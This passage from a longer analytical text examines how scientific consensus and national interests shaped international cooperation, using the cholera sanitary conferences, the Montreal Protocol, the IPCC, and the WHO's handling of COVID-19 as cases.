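In a chapter of *Can Nations Agree?* (Cooper, Eichengreen and colleagues, 1989), the American economist Richard Cooper used this history to examine why governments found it so hard to coordinate their economic policies. He chose public health as a comparison because governments hardly disputed the goal of avoiding cholera. They still failed to cooperate for decades, so he reasoned that the obstacle must have been disagreement about which measures would work.

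Quarantine has a certain and immediate cost, but its benefit depends on how the disease spreads. If quarantine costs a trading nation £1 million a year and an epidemic would cost it £5 million, the nation will expect to gain from quarantine only if it believes that quarantine lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 20 percentage points. A government that thinks cholera rises from the local soil will put that reduction near zero and refuse to quarantine. If it becomes convinced that ships carry the disease, it may accept, although its interests have not changed. Cooper concluded that countries could not cooperate until scientists agreed on cause and effect, and he suspected that disagreement among economists was delaying economic cooperation in the same way.

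Fidler similarly credits germ theory with allowing diplomats to write better-informed rules. But the dates fit Cooper's argument only loosely. Governments signed the first Venice convention seven months before the Hamburg epidemic, and Howland reports that most scientists began to accept Koch's explanation only after that epidemic. Delegates were still voicing doubts in 1893 and 1894. The plague treaty of 1897 also came before anyone had shown how plague spreads. The 1903 convention fits much better, and it matters more because a historian of the conferences, cited by Berridge and colleagues, calls it the first effective one. Governments could therefore agree on a treaty without scientific consensus, though they may have needed consensus for one that worked well.

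The conventions of the 1890s were possible without scientific consensus partly because other governments could copy Britain's procedures without agreeing on why they worked. Britain had been inspecting ships, disinfecting them and isolating the sick since before Koch's work was accepted. Anti-contagionists had promoted these methods for the wrong reasons, but the methods worked better than the traditional quarantine favoured by contagionists, who were right that the disease was contagious.

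### Trade and empire

Howland argues that governments took so long to agree mainly because they would not give up control over their own territory, and that faulty medicine mattered less. His main evidence is the 1881 conference in Washington, where delegates did not discuss the science of disease. The United States proposed that its consuls in foreign ports certify the health of ships before they sailed for America. Spain's delegate objected that this would infringe national sovereignty, and the conference settled for certificates from the local authorities, which a consul could endorse. It also recommended offices in Vienna and Havana to circulate news of outbreaks. The final document never became a treaty, so it bound no government.

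The hosts also had a sovereignty problem. James Cabell, an American delegate, later explained in *A Brief Historical Notice of the Origin and Progress of International Hygiene* that court rulings appeared to bar the federal government from signing a treaty to enforce quarantine, since local authorities had the right to keep ships out. His delegation supported international commissions to study epidemics in principle, but voted against them because it feared they would overload the main proposal. The 1859 conference had likewise left medical theory aside, and it too failed to produce a lasting treaty.

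The Washington conference is good evidence that disagreement about cholera was not the only obstacle to cooperation, but it does not prove that the disagreement was harmless. A government that was certain foreign inspectors would keep cholera out might have been more willing to let them into its ports.

According to a stronger version of the rival explanation, interests decided which theory each government believed. The obvious example is Britain, whose companies owned most of the ships that used the Suez Canal. Cholera was endemic in British India, so if it was contagious, Britain would have to bear much of the cost of stopping it. After Koch did his decisive work in Egypt and Calcutta, the British government sent two scientists of its own to India in 1884 to check it. A committee of eminent doctors in London then endorsed their view that his bacterium did not cause the disease. *Uneasy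 Bedfellows* (Ogawa 2000) traces how political and scientific motives mixed in this episode, which ended in a journal article presented as the "official refutation" of Koch. Also in 1884, the colonial government's press in Calcutta printed *Cholera: What Can the State Do to Prevent It?* by James McNabb Cuningham, a senior sanitary official in India who opposed quarantine. *Public Health, Authority, and the Colonial State* (Williams 2021) is about that work.

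Still, British shipping interests cannot explain the whole dispute. Koch's most influential opponent, Pettenkofer, was a professor in Munich, several hundred kilometres from the sea, and other German scientists supported him for years. British officials had good reason to favour his theory over its rivals, but they did not invent it.

Imperial power also shaped the eventual agreements. The 1892 convention reorganised the board that ran quarantine in Egypt, which Britain had occupied ten years earlier. Egypt now appointed only four of the board's members, and foreigners dominated it. European governments had wanted such control for half a century. According to Cabell, the European consuls refused to recognise a new health board in 1840 because Egypt's ruler had left them off it. The 1894 convention set up stations along the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf to inspect Muslim pilgrims. Howland calls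 both treaties impositions on the weakened Ottoman Empire and the people who lived in or passed through its lands. He argues that Europeans were able to agree in the 1890s because most of the burden fell on others.

It is hard to say which explanation is right, because the science changed nations' interests. In the example above, no evidence would persuade a nation to accept quarantine if the lost trade cost £6 million, more than the epidemic would cost. But knowledge of the incubation period shortened detention, and a better understanding of transmission allowed ports to disinfect ships and let them go, so the cost to traders fell. By the 1890s Britain could accept international rules that resembled its own practice. Cooper can attribute this to knowledge and Howland to trade, and both would be partly right.

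The case is harder still to interpret because international organisation was growing in many fields. Berridge and colleagues cite a count of nearly 3,000 international gatherings between 1815 and 1914, on subjects from statistics to the slave trade. Governments might have signed some kind of health convention around 1900 even without Koch's cholera research in Egypt.

In 1894 Koch called the cholera treaties superfluous, because every country ought "to seize cholera by the throat and stamp it out" at home. Fidler agrees that domestic sanitation did more than treaties to reduce deaths from infectious disease in many Western countries. Better knowledge can therefore make cooperation less necessary, as it did when cities learned that clean water would protect them whatever their neighbours did.

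### What negotiators knew about ozone in 1987

No country can protect the ozone layer above its territory by acting alone. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine at high altitude, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. People often cite the protocol as a treaty that followed from settled science.

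The science was not settled, and negotiators relied mainly on a 1986 international assessment by about 150 scientists. Its models projected that if emissions continued at the 1980 rate, ozone would decline by about 9% on average late in the twenty-first century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the parties were acting on theory and models, before anyone could firmly attribute measured damage to CFCs.

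By then scientists knew of a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. Models had not predicted this, and researchers were still considering whether the cause was chlorine, changes in air currents or changes in the sun's activity. Benedick says the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. In September 1987, researchers using aircraft based in Chile gathered strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but they did not announce their results until two weeks after the signing.

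The ozone agreements suggest that governments can agree on a treaty without scientific consensus, but that consensus affects how much they will do. They agreed to halve CFCs while the evidence was incomplete. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

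National interests also favoured the treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites an official American estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits, mostly from avoided cancers, of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country took part. By that estimate, the United States did not face a prisoners' dilemma. The negotiating positions also reflected self-interest. The United States and its allies, which had already restricted spray cans, first proposed that everyone do the same, while the European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, proposed a limit on capacity.

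The protocol's trade restrictions changed the incentives for other countries. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett, who later designed the threshold experiments in Magdeburg, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules turned the treaty into a coordination game. A country loses little by staying out when few others belong, but it loses customers and suppliers once most of the large markets have joined, so each new member gives the rest a stronger reason to join. To ensure that the treaty started with enough members, negotiators delayed its entry into force until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

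Every member of the United Nations has since joined, so governments have rarely had to use the restrictions, and their effect is hard to measure. They probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to pay for the transition, so money may have mattered as much as the threat of restrictions. The projected harm and the modest cost of avoiding it better explain why the United States and Europe wanted a treaty in the first place, which neither the restrictions nor the fund can account for.

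### Epistemic communities and their critics

The political scientist Peter Haas used the ozone case to develop his theory of epistemic communities. In a 1992 article introducing the idea, he described these as networks of experts who share causal beliefs, tests of validity, the values that motivate them and a policy they want adopted. According to the theory, a government that does not understand a new problem cannot tell what its own interests are, so it asks experts. If the experts gain posts in ministries and international agencies, they can shape how those bodies define the national interest. When members of the same network advise several governments, those governments begin to want compatible things.

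On ozone, Haas pointed to atmospheric scientists and their allies in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), who pressed for controls before most governments wanted them. His earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean is perhaps a better test because it compared countries under the same agreement. Governments that had brought members of the network into their administrations tended to adopt stronger controls.

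Cholera shows what happens without such a network. Koch and Pettenkofer disagreed about the cause of the disease and about what would count as proof. In October 1892 Pettenkofer drank a broth of Koch's bacteria to show that they could not cause cholera on their own. He had only mild diarrhoea and thought he had proved his point, but Koch's supporters were not persuaded. A minister who consulted both men could have picked whichever answer suited him.

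Haas's critics doubt that scientific advice is ever as independent of politics as his theory requires. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that the 1986 assessment did not point to one policy. American officials read it as a case for deep cuts, while some European governments saw a reason to wait. In her view, the outcome depended on how intermediaries between science and government framed the findings. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, shifted attention from future ozone loss, which the models could not predict reliably, to the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, which was simpler to calculate and made large cuts look necessary. Litfin also thought that the Antarctic ozone hole swayed negotiators even though they had agreed to disregard it. If she is right, people with a policy in mind selected and framed the science that governments used.

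Radoslav Dimitrov criticised the theory on different grounds in *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), which compared ozone with deforestation. He found that different kinds of knowledge should be treated separately. Scientists knew a lot about the causes of deforestation, but much less about how forest loss in one country harmed others. Governments therefore had no clear reason to want a forest treaty, and they never concluded one. The harm across borders from ozone depletion was clear. Dimitrov accepts that science influences governments, but mainly when it shows them what they stand to lose through others' actions.

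Haas had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that governments can hardly choose the science that suits their interests if they do not yet know what those interests are. He also proposed a way to tell experts from lobbyists. An epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), he added that scientists have more influence when they reach their conclusions at a distance from governments, before politicians have chosen sides.

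His reply works best for new problems, such as ozone in 1974, when few governments had a settled position. It works less well for cholera, since British shipowners knew well what quarantine cost them. The test of withdrawal is sensible but hard to apply, because networks that turn out to be right never face it.

### Climate

Agreement on the facts has not been sufficient for cooperation on climate change. The IPCC has grown more certain with every report, and governments have approved each summary, but climate policy has not become steadily stronger since 1990.

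| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | Next major agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Not yet clearly distinguishable from natural variation | 1992: a framework convention without binding cuts |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits for rich countries |
| 2007 | Very likely (over 90%) the main cause of recent warming | 2009: voluntary pledges at Copenhagen |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (over 95%) the main cause | 2015: the Paris Agreement, with targets that each country chooses |
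| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet | 2023: a call to move away from fossil fuels |

Governments accepted binding national emissions limits in 1997, when the evidence was much weaker than it is now, but they have since moved to pledges that nobody can enforce. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but in 2025 UNEP estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century even if every country carried out its current pledge, and by 2.8°C under existing policies.

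Some of this failure comes from disputes about the facts, notably in the United States, where several administrations have questioned climate science. But when the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, it was objecting to the cost and to who would pay it. Canada accepted the science, ratified Kyoto and then withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. These cases refute the claim that shared scientific assessment is sufficient for cooperation.

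The comparison with ozone suggests why cooperation on climate has been harder. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. No climate treaty has trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. The threshold experiments suggest another reason, which is that climate scientists can't say exactly how much warming would set off a catastrophe. Haas also blames the IPCC's design, arguing that governments kept too much control for its scientists to have the influence that ozone scientists had. That may be true, but an independent panel would have faced the same opposition from oil exporters.

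The IPCC has nevertheless had traceable effects. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, it found that staying within that limit would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero around 2050. Within days the British government asked its official climate advisers whether it should change its long-term target. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. Many other governments adopted the same goal. UNEP also notes that projected warming this century was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, so policies and cheaper clean energy have achieved something. Assessment gave governments a useful common target and date, although many are not on course to meet it.

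### What a few cases can show

Three cases are enough to refute a claim that something always happens, but too few to measure how much shared knowledge usually contributes to cooperation. Scholars also chose these cases knowing how they ended. The ozone treaty is famous because it worked, and a researcher who studied only famous treaties would miss dangers that scientists described well but governments ignored. Dimitrov's study of forests helps correct this bias, but studies of cases without a treaty are rarer because there is less to study.

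The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of scientific knowledge. Evidence of harm across borders was stronger for ozone depletion than for cholera in 1881, but ozone-depleting chemicals also had cheap substitutes and few producers, and were subject to trade restrictions. Even within a single case, knowledge and interests often changed together, as when better science shortened quarantine.

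On 4 March 1988 the head of DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, told three US senators that the scientific evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel on ozone trends published its findings on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company was developing substitutes and had a good deal to gain from a phase-out, but this was already true at the start of the month, which suggests that commercial interest alone does not explain the change.

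## The WHO and virologists during COVID-19

In January 2020 governments had far more shared science than the delegates who argued over cholera. The WHO collected outbreak reports under binding rules, and laboratories could identify a new virus within days. Virologists answered some questions about COVID-19 so convincingly that hardly any government disputed them. The WHO was late or wrong on other questions, and its strongest warning had little effect.

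### How the International Health Regulations work

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China initially concealed an outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it, and must then tell the WHO within 24 hours if it could be an international emergency. It must report any event that meets at least two of four conditions: the event seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, or carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Fear of such restrictions also gives governments a reason not to report outbreaks.

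The WHO can act on a news story or a message from another country before the government concerned has reported anything. It can ask that government to verify the information, but it can't send investigators without the government's permission.

If an outbreak looks serious enough, the Director-General calls an emergency committee of outside experts. The affected state may present its views to the committee, which then advises the Director-General, who alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A declaration usually comes with recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding. A state that goes further, for instance by turning travellers away, must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider. The Regulations set no penalty for refusing to reconsider or for hiding an outbreak.

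The WHO therefore has to rely on its epistemic authority. In May 2020 its member states asked for an independent review of how they and the organisation had handled the pandemic. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the Regulations held back rapid action through their step-by-step verification and their emphasis on what states should not do.

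### What virologists settled within weeks

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the new virus by 2 January 2020, and China's disease control agency had isolated the virus by 7 January. The first public genome, sequenced in Shanghai, appeared on 11 January. The Chinese government had held the genome back for more than a week, according to the Associated Press investigation *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020).

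Scientists elsewhere then moved fast. On 13 January the WHO published instructions for a test designed in Berlin. The same day, the American company Moderna and US government scientists settled on the genetic sequence for a vaccine. Earlier work on SARS and on MERS, another coronavirus disease, had shown them to target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund created after the West African Ebola epidemic, was sponsoring vaccine candidates by 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases.

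Governments accepted these results whatever they thought of China or the WHO, mainly because their own scientists could check them. Laboratories in dozens of countries sequenced the virus from local patients and found nearly the same genome.

Treatments were more contentious. In the spring of 2020, the presidents of the United States and Brazil promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. By June, a large British trial called Recovery had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. Most doctors followed the evidence, but Brazil's president kept recommending hydroxychloroquine.

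Naming variants of the virus also needed diplomacy. Newspapers had been naming them after the countries that first reported them, which gave governments a reason not to look for new ones. In May 2021 the WHO assigned the variants Greek letters, and the press and most governments soon adopted the names. Later that year the WHO skipped nu, because it sounds like "new", and xi, because Xi is a common surname, and called the next variant omicron.

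### The influenza network

The WHO's influenza network has produced shared assessments since 1952. Flu viruses change so quickly that an old vaccine may not work against a new strain, and manufacturers need about six months to make a new vaccine, so someone has to forecast which strains will be circulating. Laboratories in about 130 countries test patients' samples all year and send a selection of viruses to larger centres in cities such as Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. Scientists there sequence the viruses and test whether antibodies against the existing vaccine strains still block them. They meet every February to recommend strains for the northern winter and every September for the southern one. National regulators make the final choice and nearly always follow the recommendation.

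Some forecasts fail. The main strain in the winter of 2014–15 had changed since the February meeting, and that season's vaccine reduced Americans' risk of illness by only about 19%. The network kept its authority, probably because everyone involved understands that it is making a forecast and will make another six months later.

Manufacturers and regulators also have an incentive to settle on the same flu strains, because manufacturers want to make a vaccine that regulators will approve, and regulators want one that manufacturers can supply. This is a coordination game like the one with the stalled car, and an agreed forecast is enough to solve it. In March 2025, even though the United States had decided to leave the WHO, its Food and Drug Administration chose the strains the WHO had recommended, after cancelling the meeting at which its own advisers would have discussed the choice.

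The network's worst crisis was over access to vaccines, not the quality of its science. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending it samples of the deadly H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. Governments took four years to negotiate a remedy, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, companies that use the network's viruses help fund the network and promise the WHO a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic.

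### Human-to-human transmission

The WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from an email inquiry by Taiwan's disease control agency, a translated Chinese news story on a monitoring website, and a bulletin from the Wuhan health authorities that the WHO's office in China noticed. It asked China for details the next day and alerted every government on 5 January. Nobody outside China could yet tell whether patients had caught the disease from each other or from something at a seafood market.

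The Independent Panel later judged that by the end of December there were signs, but no proof, that people were infecting each other. The WHO's public statements were more reassuring. The WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), an outbreak notice dated 12 January, reported no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission", and praised the quality of the investigation in Wuhan.

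On 14 January the WHO issued two messages about human-to-human transmission. According to the WHO's timeline, Maria Van Kerkhove, who led its technical work on the outbreak, told reporters that limited transmission might have occurred within families and that this would be unsurprising after SARS and MERS. The same day, the WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. Fox News and many others later criticised the WHO for the tweet. Business Insider, citing a report in the *Guardian*, attributed the tweet to unease inside the WHO about Van Kerkhove's warning.

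Chinese experts confirmed on national television on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. Two days later, a WHO team that had visited Wuhan agreed. The Associated Press later reported that senior Chinese officials had privately concluded by 14 January that they probably faced a pandemic.

The WHO lacked information in those weeks largely because the Chinese government withheld it. The WHO's wording also made the problem worse. "No clear evidence" fairly described what China had shown the WHO, but a busy health minister could easily have read the phrase as good news. The Independent Panel thought the WHO should have told governments to assume human-to-human transmission until evidence showed otherwise, a reasonable assumption for any new respiratory virus. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) treats this as a missed opportunity to shift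 the burden of proof.

A rule of that kind would produce false alarms, which the WHO had reason to fear. In 2009 it had declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than expected, and European parliamentarians then accused it of exaggerating. But a false alarm would have led governments to waste some effort on preparation for a few weeks, which is a small harm compared with being unprepared for COVID-19.

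### The divided committee

The emergency committee first met on 22 and 23 January, when China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. Chinese officials reported "fourth-generation" cases in Wuhan, meaning the virus had passed along a chain of several people. The committee accepted that human-to-human transmission was occurring and heard an early estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. Its members still could not agree whether to recommend a declaration.

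According to the WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because a declaration is "restrictive and binary". The Regulations allowed the WHO either to declare a full emergency or to make no declaration. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

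By 30 January China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them. Only seven of those 83 patients had not been to China. The committee recommended a declaration, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made one that day. The Independent Panel believes that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee had much the same facts at that first meeting as the Panel had later, so they disagreed mainly about how bad an outbreak should get before the WHO declares an emergency.

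The committee also took care not to offend China. The WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) asked the world to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China" and welcomed the country's commitment to transparency. The Los Angeles Times reported that WHO officials were privately frustrated at how little China was telling them. Flattery may have been the only way to get more data, since the WHO could not demand it. But the public praise made the WHO look biased, and critics have quoted it ever since.

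In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and only six were in favour, so a divided committee need no longer cause delay. Governments also amended the Regulations in June 2024, with effect from September 2025. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency" for an outbreak that is spreading widely, or could well do so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. This is a level above the existing emergency declaration, whereas the committee had wanted one below it.

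### February 2020

When it recommended the declaration, the committee advised that countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated the sick, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Most governments did very little of this until March. The Independent Panel first concluded this in a progress report, described in UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021), and in its final report it called February 2020 "a lost month".

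The Independent Panel gave two reasons for governments' slow response. Many did not appreciate the threat or know what to do about it, while others were unsure how serious the disease would be, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Many also did not understand that the declaration of 30 January was the strongest the WHO could make, so they pressed it to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word the International Health Regulations did not then contain. The WHO did so on 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and governments then began to act. Hospitals in several countries were filling up by then, so it is impossible to say how much difference the word itself made.

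South Korea and Italy received the same WHO declaration on the same day, so what the WHO told them can't explain why they responded differently in February. The Independent Panel examined 28 countries and found that those which took the threat seriously early did much better. Several of these early responders, including Singapore and Vietnam, had suffered from SARS in 2003 and reorganised their health agencies afterwards. The panel chose the 28 partly for their death rates, which makes it easy to find virtues in the successful ones with hindsight. Even so, direct experience of an epidemic seems to have made governments readier to act on a warning.

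This inaction was different from the free-riding in the threshold experiments, where a student who kept back a chip gained at the group's expense. Governments that failed to buy tests and protective clothing in February did not act on knowledge that every government already had, and they mostly harmed their own people.

In the Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021), Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, described the reviewers' failure to assign blame as a weakness of their report, which did not specifically blame China or Tedros.

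### Travel restrictions

The committee had recommended no restrictions on travel or trade, but governments quickly ignored this part of the WHO's advice. On 31 January the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China, and by 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO of measures that significantly interfered with international traffic. Sixteen specialists in health law, including Gostin, wrote in the *Lancet* that month that many of these restrictions violated the Regulations.

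The WHO's advice rested on two arguments. The first was that closing borders delays a disease without stopping it, as experience with earlier epidemics suggested. The second was that if countries that report outbreaks lose trade and tourists, other countries will hide theirs. South Africa's experience supports the second argument. In November 2021 its scientists discovered the omicron variant and announced it within days. Britain and many other countries immediately stopped flights from southern Africa, although omicron was already in the Netherlands. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for good science.

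Studies published since suggest that restrictions did more than the WHO expected but less than their supporters hoped. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) used a model of global travel to estimate that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of China by only three to five days, but reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. The paper also estimated that cutting travel to and from China by 90% would make little difference to the epidemic's course unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half.

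A review by Burns and colleagues (2021) for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, found 62 studies of travel measures during the pandemic. The reviewers had little confidence in most of the results, and 49 of the studies were modelling exercises. The best case for travel restrictions is probably New Zealand, which shut out almost all foreigners in March 2020, eliminated the virus for long periods, and had very few deaths until most people had been vaccinated. But New Zealand is a remote island country, and it combined closed borders with a strict lockdown.

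Governments that broke with the WHO on travel were not simply rejecting science. The WHO had based its general advice on a reasonable worry about incentives and some thin evidence, and the advice suited certain countries badly. Medical Brief reports that the Independent Panel also thought the rules hindered the WHO by making travel restrictions a last resort. The United States made the opposite mistake. It limited travel from China but then used the time this gained poorly, and it lacked enough working tests for most of February.

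### Masks

At the start of the pandemic, the WHO advised healthy people outside hospitals not to wear masks. As late as 6 April 2020, it said that no evidence showed masks would protect the general public from COVID-19, and warned that masks could give people a false sense of security. It also feared that the public would buy up supplies that nurses and doctors needed. This danger was real, since Tedros had warned in early February of supply delays of four to six months, and by April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

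George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, said in March that people in Europe and the United States were making a big mistake by not wearing masks. In April Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and four colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that governments should encourage masks as a precaution, without waiting for trials, because the likely harm was small. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recommended cloth face coverings a few days earlier. On 5 June the WHO changed its advice and asked governments to encourage masks in crowded places where the virus was spreading.

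Later trials did not settle the matter. In a Danish trial with about 6,000 participants, 1.8% of people advised to wear surgical masks became infected, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A much larger trial, with more than 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages, raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9% overall, and the benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. The effect would presumably be larger if more than 42% of people wore masks properly.

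The WHO's April 2020 advice on masks accurately described the limited evidence but was poor guidance on what to do. The WHO also gave people reason to suspect that it was adjusting its scientific claims to influence their behaviour, because it mixed a claim about whether masks work with a concern about who should get them.

### Airborne transmission

The longest dispute was about how the virus spreads between people. In a video released on 28 February 2020, the WHO said that it travels in droplets too heavy to go more than about a metre. If so, people should keep their distance, wash their hands and clean surfaces. Other scientists thought people mostly caught it by inhaling much finer particles, called aerosols, which can hang in the air of a room for hours. Protection against aerosols requires ventilation, air filters and close-fitting masks, and plastic screens do little good.

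On 28 March 2020 the WHO said on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called contrary claims misinformation. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces how slowly the WHO retreated from this position.

| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
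| July 2020 | Airborne transmission possible but unproven |
| November 2020 | Recommends better ventilation without explaining why |
| April 2021 | Aerosols matter, though it avoids the word "airborne" |
| December 2021 | A web page accepts airborne transmission at short and long range |
| April 2024 | New terms that class all inhaled particles as airborne |

In July 2020, 239 scientists from 32 countries published an open letter setting out the evidence for airborne transmission and asking the WHO to revise its advice. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, the WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing. It eventually changed its web page on 23 December 2021, without announcing the change. Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022), which summarises an investigation by the journal *Nature*, notes that some experts supported the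 WHO's caution while others condemned it.

Jimenez and colleagues believe the resistance began with a reaction against miasma theory, which had divided the cholera conferences. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, was trying to persuade people that disease spread by contact rather than bad air, and dismissed airborne transmission as very unlikely. His view became orthodox. Doctors thought even tuberculosis spread by droplets until an experiment published in 1962 showed that it was airborne. By 2020 most infection control specialists accepted a disease as airborne only if it had clearly infected people in different rooms.

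The choice of advisers reinforced this view. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, found that hospital doctors specialising in infection control dominated the committees that advised the WHO and several governments. These doctors trusted clinical trials and gave little weight to the physics of particles. The committees included few of the chemists and engineers who studied aerosols. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* similarly reports that the expert group the WHO relied on had limited contact in 2020 with research on how aerosols behave.

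Money and supplies may have mattered too, because airborne precautions are expensive and N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, were scarce. *How did we get here* records that health agencies at first recommended these respirators only for staff carrying out procedures such as inserting a breathing tube. If the WHO had accepted that the virus was airborne, hospitals would have needed them for nearly everyone who treated COVID-19 patients.

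All of these accounts of the WHO's reasons come from its critics, and Greenhalgh co-wrote both of the main ones. She and her co-authors acknowledge that some scientists still disagree with them about how much of the spread is airborne. But the main facts about what the WHO said, and when, are on the public record. The American CDC was just as hesitant. It posted a statement accepting airborne transmission in September 2020, withdrew it three days later, and did not acknowledge the importance of inhaled aerosols until May 2021.

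Japan, by contrast, accepted airborne transmission early, based on data that was also available to other governments. In the spring of 2020, its government told people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Governments that followed the WHO more closely spent heavily on disinfecting surfaces and putting up screens, and some kept people out of parks, where the risk was low.

In January 2020 the WHO lacked evidence because China withheld it. This time the evidence was public, but the WHO's own process failed to incorporate it. Clark and colleagues treat involving the right people as a matter of legitimacy, but here a narrow choice of experts also made the assessment less accurate.

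In November 2021 the WHO began a consultation on terminology that included some of its critics. Yuguo Li, a building scientist at the University of Hong Kong, was one of the consultation's two chairs. Li and at least five other members, including Linsey Marr and Lidia Morawska, also signed the paper by Jimenez and colleagues. The resulting WHO report, *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024), drops the distinction between droplets and aerosols because the particles people breathe out come in a continuous range of sizes. It calls them all "infectious respiratory particles". Transmission is airborne when someone inhales the particles, at any distance, and "direct deposition" when they land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. The African, Chinese, European and American disease control agencies endorsed the terms.

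The group agreed on these terms more easily than on what hospitals should do. According to CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens*, the group did not recommend full airborne precautions against short-range transmission, partly because poorer countries might not be able to get enough respirators. Joe Vipond, a Canadian emergency doctor who campaigns for masks, welcomed the admission that COVID-19 is airborne but argued that equity should mean good protection for everyone. The WHO left its guidance on protective measures unchanged pending more research.

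### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. In the order, he accused the organisation of mishandling the pandemic, failing to reform, giving in to political pressure from its members, and charging the United States far more than China. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

The deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, added that the WHO had ignored Taiwan's warning about Wuhan at the end of 2019, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. The complaint is overstated. The Independent Panel describes Taiwan's message as a request for information, prompted by news reports, and the WHO questioned China the next day. Taiwanese officials say they mentioned patients in isolation, which should have suggested that the disease was contagious. The charge that the WHO deferred to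 China in public is much stronger, although governments, including the American one, wrote the rules that made it so dependent on China's goodwill.

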